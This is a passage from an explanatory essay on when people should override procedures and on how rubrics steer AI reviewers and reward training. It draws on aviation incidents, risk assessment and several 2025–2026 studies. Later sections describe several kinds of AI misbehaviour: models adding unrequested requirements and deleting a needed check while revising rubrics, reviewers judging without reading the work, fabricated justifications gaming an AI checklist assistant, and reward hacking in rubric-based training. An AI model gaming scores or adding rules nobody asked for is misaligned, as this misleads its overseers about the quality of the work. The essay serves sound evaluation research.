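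A heavier aircraft should not need less runway. At or below the maximum landing weight, the program added a safety margin for every failed system, so the crew's first calculation included nine margins. Above that weight, it added only one. The ATSB judged the first method overly conservative, and Airbus changed the program. The crew were right not to take "no result" as proof that they couldn't land. They reran the program with better data instead of ignoring it, and checked how the aircraft handled before the approach. They stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway without using maximum braking throughout.

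Three extra pilots happened to be in the cockpit and helped with the calculation and the announcements. The investigators thought the two operating pilots would probably have responded much the same way alone, though perhaps more slowly. They also found that the crew had followed standard procedures, so Qantas 32 is a poor example of pilots abandoning procedure. The crew used their judgment mainly to decide whether they could trust the procedures, and mostly concluded that they could.

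The engine had failed partly because people on the ground departed from procedure without good reason. One of its oil pipes had too thin a wall and cracked. Staff at the Rolls-Royce factory that made the pipe thought it acceptable not to report defects they considered minor. In 2009 an engineer noticed that pipes already in service might have thin walls, and asked for approval to leave them in use. The company's procedure required the chief engineer and a quality director to sign such approvals, but nobody asked either of them. Rolls-Royce later found that only 7 of 138 similar approvals from 2009 to 2011 had followed the procedure.

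Nearly all of those departures were harmless. When the right people reviewed the other approvals, they found no further safety problems. The habit probably survived because staff who skipped a signature almost never saw a bad result. The factory's procedures were also ambiguous in places, so carelessness was only partly to blame. But nobody there faced an emergency, and the engineer could have waited for two signatures.

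### What US law lets a pilot do

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. Section 121.557, a separate rule for airlines, also lets the pilot deviate from prescribed operating procedures in an emergency, but always requires a report.

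These conditions are narrower than a general right to use judgment. A pilot may depart from the rules only in an emergency that leaves no time to ask anyone, and only as far as necessary. Somebody may examine the pilot's reasons later. The Rolls-Royce approvals would not have met the first condition.

### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose work in the 1950s began the comparison of experts with formulas, gave the classic example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula based on age, profession and personality gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

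Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to override. A broken leg is a plain fact, and everyone can see that it decides the matter. Most reasons experts give for overriding a formula are less certain, such as a feeling that an offender has really changed. Fixed formulas beat expert judgment slightly on average, and an expert who overrides a formula often enough is back to using judgment. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to override find too many exceptions, so they reverse more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

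Offender risk assessment provides a direct test, because assessors usually record both the original risk level and any change they make to it. In Quebec, assessors score an offender on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total gives a risk level, which they may then raise or lower. Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018) that the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. J. Stephen Wormith, Sarah Hogg and Lina Guzzo had found the same in Ontario in 2012. Assessors there mostly raised the level, particularly often for people convicted of sexual offences.

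That pattern suggests one reason for the loss of accuracy. An assessor may be thinking about how terrible another offence would be, whereas the score estimates how likely one is. It can be reasonable to supervise a man closely because of a small chance that he will do something very serious. But an official who raises his risk level for that reason is recording a decision about acceptable risk as a prediction. An office could avoid the confusion by leaving the risk level unchanged and recording the extra supervision separately.

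The studies may also make overrides look somewhat worse than they are. People whom an assessor moves to a higher risk level may get closer supervision, and if this prevents some offences, the assessor will seem to have been wrong about them. Closer supervision can also reveal more offences, which would make overrides look better than they are. Neither possibility gives much reason to think that assessors are good at spotting exceptions.

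### Why the cockpit differs from the parole office

The most obvious difference is feedback. A pilot who starts the auxiliary power unit can see within moments whether it is running. An assessor who raises someone's risk level may wait years to find out whether that person reoffends, and may have changed jobs by then. An assessor who doesn't learn the results can make the same mistake hundreds of times and grow more confident in it.

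Pilots don't always get good feedback either. The Bedford crew, who skipped their control checks, lacked it just as the staff at Rolls-Royce did.

How much time the checker has also matters. The captain of flight 1549 had no time to ask anyone whether to take the checklist items out of order. An assessor usually has days, and can ask a colleague who hasn't met the offender to review the reasons for an override. The Qantas crew also had time, and used much of it to find out whether their doubts were justified.

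The exceptional fact was also plain to both pilots, who could see that they were at 3,000 feet with almost no thrust and a three-page checklist in front of them. By contrast, an assessor who overrides a score because an offender seems insincere is relying on an impression that a colleague might not share.

Another difference is whether the procedure has a track record in cases like the one at hand. I think people overlook this more in practice than in theory.

 

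An override is easier to justify when a procedure is used outside the conditions it was designed for. Nobody had tested the dual-engine checklist at 3,000 feet, so the captain disregarded very little evidence by taking a step early. An assessor who overrides a risk score disregards much more, because the score is based on the records of many offenders similar to the one being assessed.

### Judging the whole last

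Some designs allow judgment but limit when and how people use it. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed one for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). People deciding whether to buy a company, for example, first agree on the few factors that matter, such as the quality of its managers and its likely revenue. They score each factor separately, on its own evidence, and only then discuss the decision as a whole. They don't have to add up the scores, so they can still give great weight to one alarming fact.

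The order matters because an interviewer who likes a candidate in the first minute tends to judge later answers more favorably. If the interviewer has to score reliability before asking about teamwork, a good impression on one is less likely to raise the score on the other.

Kahneman had tried this in the Israeli army in the 1950s, as he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He told interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits and score each one before going on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating of the recruit as a soldier. That intuitive rating predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six scores, and much better than the old interviews had.

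Research on hiring supports the structured part of the design. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of studies of selection methods and estimated that interview scores have a correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If scores and performance follow bell-shaped distributions, an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two random candidates gets the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% by chance.

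That gain is useful, but it leaves plenty of mistakes. It also doesn't show that a final overall judgment adds anything, because many employers just total the scores. The results from Kahneman's recruits are better evidence on that point, and the overall rating did only as well as the total. The main benefit of a final judgment may be that interviewers accept the structure more willingly if they have the last word.

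Letting managers overrule a hiring test can lead to worse hires. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. If those managers had been spotting candidates the test had misjudged, their workers should have stayed longer.

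### Keeping an override log

An organization can find out whether its checkers override a procedure well by requiring them to write down the reason for each override and later comparing it with the outcome. Suppose a food company uses a points formula to accept or reject deliveries based on paperwork, temperature and the supplier's history, but lets checkers override it. Suppose also that they do so 60 times in a year, and that the company has a laboratory test every one of those deliveries, including the rejected ones.

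| Override | Written reason | Number | Checker was right | Formula was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a delivery the formula rejected | Reliable supplier | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Accepted a delivery the formula rejected | Faulty thermometer | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Rejected a delivery the formula accepted | Torn packaging | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected a delivery the formula accepted | Something seemed wrong | 8 | 3 | 5 |
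| All | | 60 | 26 | 34 |

With the overrides, the company made eight more wrong decisions than it would have by always following the formula (34 − 26). The mix of errors was also worse. Checkers let in 26 flawed deliveries that the formula would have rejected and stopped 12 that it would have accepted, so 14 more flawed deliveries got through, while the company threw away six fewer sound ones.

The reasons for the overrides suggest a better rule than the ban a manager might impose after seeing only the totals. Most of the harm came from overrides justified by "reliable supplier", probably because the formula already counts the supplier's history and the checkers were counting it again. Excluding those 30 overrides, checkers were right 20 times and wrong 10. A faulty thermometer and torn packaging are much closer to broken legs, since they are plain facts that the formula doesn't include.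 If torn packaging keeps turning up, the company can add it to the formula, and checkers will no longer need to override for it.

Overrides made for vague reasons deserve some tolerance. Checkers who felt that something was wrong stopped three flawed deliveries and wasted five sound ones. If a flawed delivery does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a wasted one (5 ÷ 3), those overrides were worthwhile even though most were mistaken.

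One year's figures are enough to act on the first row but not on the others. If checkers who cited a reliable supplier had an even chance of being right, they would get 6 or fewer right out of 30 less than 0.1% of the time. Checkers who guessed about torn packaging would get 9 or more right out of 12 about 7% of the time, so the company should keep counting before it trusts those overrides.

The log also doesn't show which exceptions checkers missed, so the company needs to test a random sample of the deliveries on which they followed the formula. Many organizations can't test both kinds of override as this one does. A parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept in prison would have done if released, and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it turned down. These organizations can judge only the overrides that led to a release or a hire, which may make their checkers look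 better or worse than they are.

How managers use the log will affect what checkers record in it. If managers punish every override that turns out badly, checkers will stop overriding even when they can see that the thermometer is broken. This is one side of Dekker's double bind. If managers never read the reasons, checkers will soon write "professional judgment" every time. Judging a checker on a series of overrides is fairer than judging on one, because a good reason sometimes leads to a wrong decision.

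## How a rubric changes an AI reviewer's verdicts

A human checker who distrusts a points formula can override it and write down why. An AI reviewer often can't, because it only answers the rubric's questions, and a fixed rule turns its answers into a verdict. The wording of the questions and the choice of rule can therefore affect the verdict more than the choice of model does.

### From answers to a verdict

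A developer gives the model the source material, one piece of work and the rubric. For a report on the security of a company's cloud storage, the source material is an inventory of the actual settings, and one rubric item might be whether the report says that anyone on the internet can read the payroll files. The model compares the report with the inventory and answers yes or no. It answers the other items in the same response or in a separate request for each. A short program then applies the rule and records a pass or a fail.

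In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, which suit facts that a reviewer can verify one at a time.

The simplest rule for yes-or-no items fails the work if the model answers no to any of them. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and on each one the model wrongly answers no for 5% of sound work. If these errors are independent, only about 60% of sound work passes (0.95¹⁰). A developer who looked at the items one by one would miss the problem, because the model answers each one correctly for 95% of sound work.

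A more lenient rule allows one failed item. The table compares the two rules for the case where exactly one item covers the flaw and always detects it.

| Rule | Sound work passed | Work with one flaw caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every item must pass | 60% | 100% |
| One item may fail | 91% | 37% |

Under the lenient rule, the reviewer catches the flaw only if it also wrongly answers no to one of the other nine items. The rule suits a rubric in which several items cover the same flaw, but is dangerous when only one item covers each flaw.

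A developer can also join the items into a paragraph and ask the model for a single verdict. The model then weighs the items itself, so it can pass work despite a trivial failure but also despite a serious one, and nobody can calculate in advance how often it will pass work with a serious failure.

### Planted flaws in security reports

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented 12 cloud environments to find out how much each of these choices matters. Each environment had an inventory with two planted weaknesses, such as publicly readable payroll files and disabled logging on the same storage account. For each environment they had two correct reports and four with a single flaw. One left out a weakness, one invented one, one placed a weakness on the wrong resource, and one exaggerated the consequences. That made 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones.

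One of the study's authors wrote a rubric with six items per environment to fit the planted weaknesses. The model Claude Opus wrote another, with twelve items per environment, from the inventories alone. Claude Sonnet then reviewed the reports with each rubric.

| Rubric | How Sonnet applied it | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written items | Yes or no for each item | 95.8% |
| Six hand-written items | One verdict on the whole paragraph | 97.9% |
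| Six hand-written items | Each item scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed | 95.8% |
| Twelve generated items | Yes or no for each item | 4.2% |
| Twelve generated items | One verdict on the whole paragraph | 4.2% |
| Twelve generated items | Each item scored 1 to 5, with 4 needed | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report, but the generated one also rejected nearly all the correct ones. Changing the reviewer made little difference. With yes-or-no answers, Opus, Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports under the hand-written rubric and 0% to 4.2% under the generated one.

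Correct reports failed the generated rubric because it required content they didn't need. In the storage environment, one item checked whether the report recommended closing public access to the payroll files, and another checked whether it mentioned missing resource locks. The correct reports described only the two weaknesses. Even on the four items that Opus ranked as most important, only 20.8% of correct reports passed.

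A longer rubric is not harmful in itself. Sonnet caught 52.1% of flawed reports with only the first two hand-written items, 74.0% with the first four, and 100% with all six. It passed the same share of correct reports each time.

Without a rubric, Sonnet, Haiku and Opus passed every correct report when asked only whether it was a correct findings report. But Sonnet also passed every report that left out a weakness, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus 75.0%. A report that describes only one of two weaknesses contains nothing false, so a reviewer not told to look for omissions can easily accept it. These results are good evidence that a rubric can direct an AI reviewer's attention to something it would otherwise overlook.

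Pass rates varied widely between models when the reviewer scored general qualities such as completeness from 1 to 5 and a report passed only if it got a 5 on each. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The rubric didn't define what deserved a 5, so each model set its own threshold, as inspectors do when asked to check for "adequate spacing".

The verdicts also depended on how many items a report could fail. On a larger set of 108 reports, a different rubric written by Opus passed 5.6% of correct reports when every item had to pass and 69.4% when one item could fail. Allowing one failure would have made the hand-written rubric miss most of the flawed reports in the storage environment, for which Asgari and colleagues publish every answer. The reviewer caught five of six flawed reports there with that rubric, but four of the five failed on a single item, so it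 would have caught only one.

The comparison between the human and the model was not quite fair, because the human author knew which weaknesses a correct report had to contain. Opus was given only the inventory and an instruction that an incomplete report should fail. It was not told that advice and minor findings were optional. A security expert with the same instructions might also have required reports to include advice. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the harm done by unstated requirements than about whether people write better rubrics than models.

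The hand-written rubric worked almost perfectly on the flaws it was written for, but it did not work for an omission its author had not anticipated. In the larger set, some reports were judged against an inventory with one extra weakness, and the reviewer using this rubric passed every otherwise correct report that left that weakness out.

### Work that people had labelled

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two public datasets with human labels, because a researcher who invents a task also decides what counts as correct. RAGTruth contains AI-written answers and news summaries that annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations and meetings that annotators had marked as consistent or inconsistent. Opus wrote ten general rubric items for each dataset and ranked them by importance, and Sonnet applied the first three,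 the first six or all ten.

| Rubric | RAGTruth: faithful passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful caught | SummEdits: consistent passed | SummEdits: inconsistent caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On RAGTruth, the first three rubric items seem worth using, but the rest do not. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unfaithful, an AI reviewer using all ten items would catch about 7 more of them than it would with no rubric, but it would also reject about 355 more faithful answers.

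One item, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported, accounted for many of the wrong rejections. More than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it. Answering a question from several passages usually requires connecting them, and the annotators had accepted that. When Sonnet read the same ten items as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. A single verdict had made no difference on the security reports, perhaps because a missing recommendation is obvious, whereas a small inference can be close enough to the source for a reviewer to accept it.

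Developers can easily miss this kind of strictness because they often build test sets by planting flaws in sound work. The rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct security reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the reports in a test set were flawed, it would give the right verdict 89% of the time, despite rejecting nearly all the correct reports.

### Credit and blame for each item

To find which items make a rubric too strict, Asgari and colleagues divide each failed report equally among the items that failed it. An item gets credit for its share of the failed reports that were flawed and blame for its share of those that were correct. Counting how often each item fails a report would be misleading, because three items may catch the same flaw.

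The rule is a case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. If the items were added to the rubric in random order, the verdict on a report would change from pass to fail at the first item that fails it. When two items fail the report, each is equally likely to come first, so the rule attributes half of the change to each.

Their worked example has four items and five reports.

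| Report | Correct or flawed | Items that failed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get ½ credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

The developer should keep item A because it has a credit of 1.5 and is the only item that catches Report 1. Removing D would let the correct Report 4 pass without missing any flawed report, because B and C still fail Report 3. The developer could also remove B or C, since other items fail the same reports. But removing B, C and D together would let Report 3 pass, so the developer has to recalculate after each deletion.

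The method needs only the reviewer's answers and a correct verdict for each report. Its weakness is that it gives an item no credit until one of the labelled reports contains the flaw that the item checks for.

### When a model revises the rubric

Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric takes little effort and seems sensible. Asgari and colleagues tested the practice on two rubrics for the security reports, one written by hand and one that Opus had drafted and then revised once after seeing 36 reports with the correct verdicts. Access to those verdicts raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to about 83%. Opus had learned from them that advice was optional, and had added an open item on whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. With that item, the reviewer caught all the omissions that nobody had planned for.

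A model then revised each rubric four times without labels.

| Model revising the rubric | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed (97.2% at the start) | Rubric with the open item: unanticipated omissions caught (100% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict, mostly because the models added requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness. In the other rubric, Opus deleted the open item in nearly every environment and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet kept the item but replaced the open question with a list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question, telling the reviewer that the inventory contained no further weakness.

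Opus understandably deleted the item because the inventories it saw contained no further weaknesses, so the item appeared to do nothing. In the storage environment, Opus objected that the item's example hinted at nonexistent problems with access keys, but the extra weakness in the hidden inventory was an access key unchanged for 400 days. A human editor might have made the same cut, though the study did not test one. Overall, the deletions did more harm than good. Of the 186 items the models removed across the revisions, 78 had been the only item to catch some flawed report, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct one.

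The rubrics still got worse when the number of items was kept fixed. Both stayed about as good as before only when models could delete or merge items but not add or tighten them. Even then, the merged items on SummEdits were longer, and the reviewer passed fewer consistent summaries.

Having the model write its own tests didn't help either. Before these revisions, a model had written 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the reviewer gave that verdict on 71 or 72 of them in every round. With the same rubric, the reviewer still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had put its unnecessary advice into the test reports that were supposed to pass, so the tests and the rubric contained the same mistake.

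On RAGTruth, revising the rubric with human labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and the reviewer still caught almost as many unfaithful ones. One round of revision without labels then lowered the share to 46.4%. In that round, the model had restored a strict test for minor details that the annotators had let pass.

Asgari and colleagues address this by treating a revision like a change to a computer program. They freeze the items that came from people or labels, and accept other changes only if the credit and blame figures support them. This kept nine of ten revised security rubrics within five percentage points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten the open item so heavily that the software classified it as new.

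Claude models wrote, revised and applied all the rubrics except the hand-written one, so models from other companies might add different requirements. The researchers also invented the main task, and one of them wrote the items that did so well on it. The figures for unanticipated omissions come from 12 reports, so 8.3% means the reviewer caught one. A fall from 12 to one or three is still too large to attribute to chance, and the damage on the human-labelled data makes the fall less likely to be a quirk of the invented reports.

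### Whether the model looks at the work

An AI reviewer answers every item, so its completion record is always full. But a nurse can tick every box without looking, and one experiment suggests that some models do much the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether answers from four other models met each rubric item. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict those decisions from the text of the item alone, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two verdicts) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

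Even a perfectly careful reviewer can give verdicts that are predictable from the rubric alone. If most answers tell the patient to see a doctor and few give the exact dose of a drug, someone who has read only the rubric can predict most of that reviewer's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues recognized this and ran a second test, in which another model wrote two answers to the same medical question, one that met the rubric item and one that violated it. A reviewer who reads the answers should pass the first and fail the second.

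Qwen got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In 17.8% it got both backwards, and in the rest it gave both answers the same verdict. A reviewer tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs and both backwards in another 25%. Assuming the pairs were as intended, about 60% of Qwen's verdicts were right, so they depended on the answers, but only weakly.

In a third test, the researchers kept the answer the same and reversed the rubric item. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for another. This result is harder to interpret, because the right verdict doesn't always reverse. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose".

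Bagaria and colleagues say that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one small, older reviewer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that stronger models do much better when they verify single items. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases. In each, a reviewer sees one rubric item and either a long research report or the full record of an AI system working on a programming task. Two groups of people independently labelled every case, agreed on 90.4%, and then settled the rest.

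| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy, research reports | Balanced accuracy, programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models were about as accurate as the people, but the comparison covers only the more clear-cut items, because Peng and colleagues removed any that were ambiguous, called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The bottom two rows suggest that a small model can read the work properly, and that Bagaria and colleagues' result may reflect their particular reviewer more than AI reviewers in general.

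In a simplified example of one remaining error, a programming assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal a secret key and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for the key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. One question in the rubric was whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its hidden instructions. The AI reviewer answered yes because the assistant had protected the key. It used a good feature of the response to answer a question about something else.

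Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. Reviewers sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole item, and sometimes added requirements the item did not contain. The second mistake resembles what the models did when they revised rubrics, except that here the rubric stayed the same and the extra requirement appeared only in the reviewer's reasoning.

Even a low error rate per item can cause a reviewer to reject much flawless work if the work must pass every item. GPT-5.4's overall error rate on programming records is 10.6%. If a reviewer wrongly failed met items at that rate, and its errors were independent, only about a third of flawless work would pass a ten-item rubric (0.894¹⁰). With 94.7% accuracy, about 58% would pass.

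The results also qualify Asgari and colleagues' finding that the choice of reviewer hardly matters. Their three reviewers came from one company and read reports a few sentences long. The programming records averaged about 49,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), and accuracy on them varied widely. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Opus also made mostly different mistakes, with any two sharing an average of only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on programming records. A developer who can afford a second reviewer would therefore probably gain more from another company's model than from running the same one twice.

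### Repeatable answers and right answers

An AI reviewer can answer consistently when a request is repeated and still be influenced by something that shouldn't matter, such as whether it grades rubric items alone or together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares these two ways of grading. When the same request was repeated, the models gave the same answers at least 98% of the time. But when Qwen3-32B graded HealthBench items together, about 11% of its answers differed from those it gave to the same items alone. All the answers matched in only 36% of conversations.

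The 36% sounds worse than it is because one different answer makes the whole set of items count as different, as with the paired food inspectors. Still, the changes could alter many verdicts where every item must pass. On another dataset, shuffling the items or adding irrelevant ones also changed the answers. A developer who only ran the same request twice would have noticed almost none of these changes.

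The researchers used GPT-4.1, a stronger model, as a reference. Qwen3-32B agreed with it on 83.0% of items when grading them one at a time and 81.5% when grading them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed on 72.9% one at a time and 77.3% together, so the comparison doesn't show that grading items together is worse. When the researchers trained the models to give the same answers either way, Qwen3-8B became more consistent, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 fell in both conditions. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so these figures don't show how often a doctor would agree with the models.

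Whether developers need to put each rubric item in a separate request probably depends on the work being checked. Peng and colleagues compared single-item requests with batches, using human labels for both. Batching made little difference on research reports, but on programming records every model they tested lost accuracy with four or five items in a request, often by ten points or more. Asgari and colleagues found that answers to the same item varied about as much between shorter and longer rubrics as between repeated runs. Their reports were short, so the evidence was easy to find.

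Repeating a request and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a reviewer that misreads an item the same way each time. They may also give a developer false confidence, because ten identical wrong answers look more convincing than one.

Whether an AI reviewer agrees with trained people is a separate question, and it is harder to measure when the work calls for interpretation. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences, and trained raters scored a sample of 60. Claude broadly agreed with the raters on which models did better, but its scores differed considerably in size from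 theirs and matched worst where the speaker's meaning was not literal. The raters and Claude used different criteria, which must account for some of the gap. Han and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to rule out weak models, but not to replace human raters.

### Making the reviewer quote its evidence

An organization that distrusts an AI reviewer's marks can ask for supporting passages from the work, just as it can ask a nurse to record the time of a dose instead of only ticking a box. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a scoring method around this idea. A model first turns a human rubric into a detailed checklist, which stays the same for every piece of work. The reviewer marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks the cited evidence against the text. A final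 step adjusts the scores to match those people gave to 200 sample pieces.

The researchers measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on student essays.

| Method | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|
| Model reads the rubric and gives a score | 0.46 |
| The same scores, adjusted to the human scale | 0.54 |
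| Full method without cited evidence | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.71 |

Adjusting the scores explains part of the improvement, and the fixed checklist probably explains much of the rest. The quotations seem to contribute little, though their effect is uncertain. Agreement fell on all four datasets when Hong and colleagues removed the evidence step, but any of these drops could have been due to chance. The full method did worse than a simpler checklist on one dataset when the reviewer was a Llama model. All the reviewers were older models, so a current one might gain less from this much structure.

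Quotations may still be worth requiring because they let a person check the reviewer's answer quickly. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence exists, but someone has to decide whether it supports the answer. In the secret key example, the reviewer could have quoted the assistant's refusal accurately and still been wrong.

The requirement works least well for omissions, since a report contains no sentence about a weakness it left out. A developer could instead ask the reviewer to list every weakness in the inventory and, beside each one, the sentence in the report that covers it. A weakness with no sentence beside it would be an omission, even if the rubric's author hadn't thought of it. This is closer to the procedures software reviewers follow than to a list of yes-or-no questions, and none of these studies tested it.

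## When the work under review is optimized for the rubric

In those experiments, nobody had written the security reports and summaries to pass the rubric. Once writers are rewarded for their rubric scores, the items become weaker evidence of quality. Suppose a teacher notices that good essays usually cite several sources, and makes citations a rubric item. Citations are decent evidence of research when students haven't seen the rubric. Once students learn that each citation earns a point, some will read more, but others will cite books they haven't opened. Surgical checklists likewise became weaker evidence once managers counted the ticks, as did audit questions that fraudsters knew in advance.

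NeurIPS, a large AI conference, requires authors to complete a checklist on research and manuscript standards. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which human authors volunteered 234 papers for review by an AI assistant, which compared each paper with its checklist answers. In a survey afterwards, over 70% found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their papers or their checklist answers. The most frequent complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

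An author who forgot to report the uncertainty of a result can revise the paper by calculating it, or can revise only the checklist answer by writing a more persuasive excuse for leaving it out. Some papers showed signs of improvement, though the study couldn't establish that the assistant was the cause. Goldberg and colleagues also tried to game the assistant and found that fabricated justifications could raise its scores. The volunteers had little reason to do this, because they were using the assistant to improve their own work.

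### One round of training

Training a model on rubric scores creates far more pressure than a conference does. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and a training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Rubrics let developers extend it to tasks such as giving medical advice, which have no answer key.

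Suppose a parent whose baby has a fever asks a model for advice, and the rubric has five items worth one point each: advise urgent care if the baby is under three months old, explain how to take a temperature, recommend fluids, suggest light clothing, and be reassuring. The model writes four answers, an AI reviewer marks each item, and a program divides each answer's points by five.

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the average |
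|---|---|---|
| Short, with only the urgent-care advice | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Short, with the urgent-care advice and fluids | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Long, with everything except the urgent-care advice | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Long, with everything, and the urgent-care advice near the end | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The training program then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In this round it favors an answer that omits what the parent most needs to know over two answers that include it.

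An answer's score can fail to reflect its quality for several reasons. The rubric may leave something out, as this one does by not penalizing urgent advice that comes too late in a long answer. The AI reviewer may give points for an item that the answer doesn't meet. Because the points are added up, an answer can also make up for missing a vital item by meeting easy ones. Each round of training changes the model only slightly, but any habit that earns undeserved points can grow over hundreds of rounds. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the work gets worse.

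### The case for rubrics as rewards

The best-known evidence in favor comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A large model wrote checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. It first read several answers of varying quality to each request, so that the items covered ways an answer could fail. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored each answer on every item 25 times and averaged the scores. A program helped score items that could be checked exactly. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item, and trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

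The trained model improved on all five benchmarks, which no alternative method achieved. Its score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same large model graded answers without a checklist, the score fell to 76.1. This is good evidence that the checklist itself helped, because the reviewer and the training method were otherwise nearly the same. Conventional reward models, which learn to give one overall score, had mixed results. One beat the checklists by a wide margin on a test of general helpfulness but made the model worse on two tests of following instructions.

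Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond compared with training on overall ratings. The smaller gain is in some ways more reassuring, because GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice science questions with known answers, whereas HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics.

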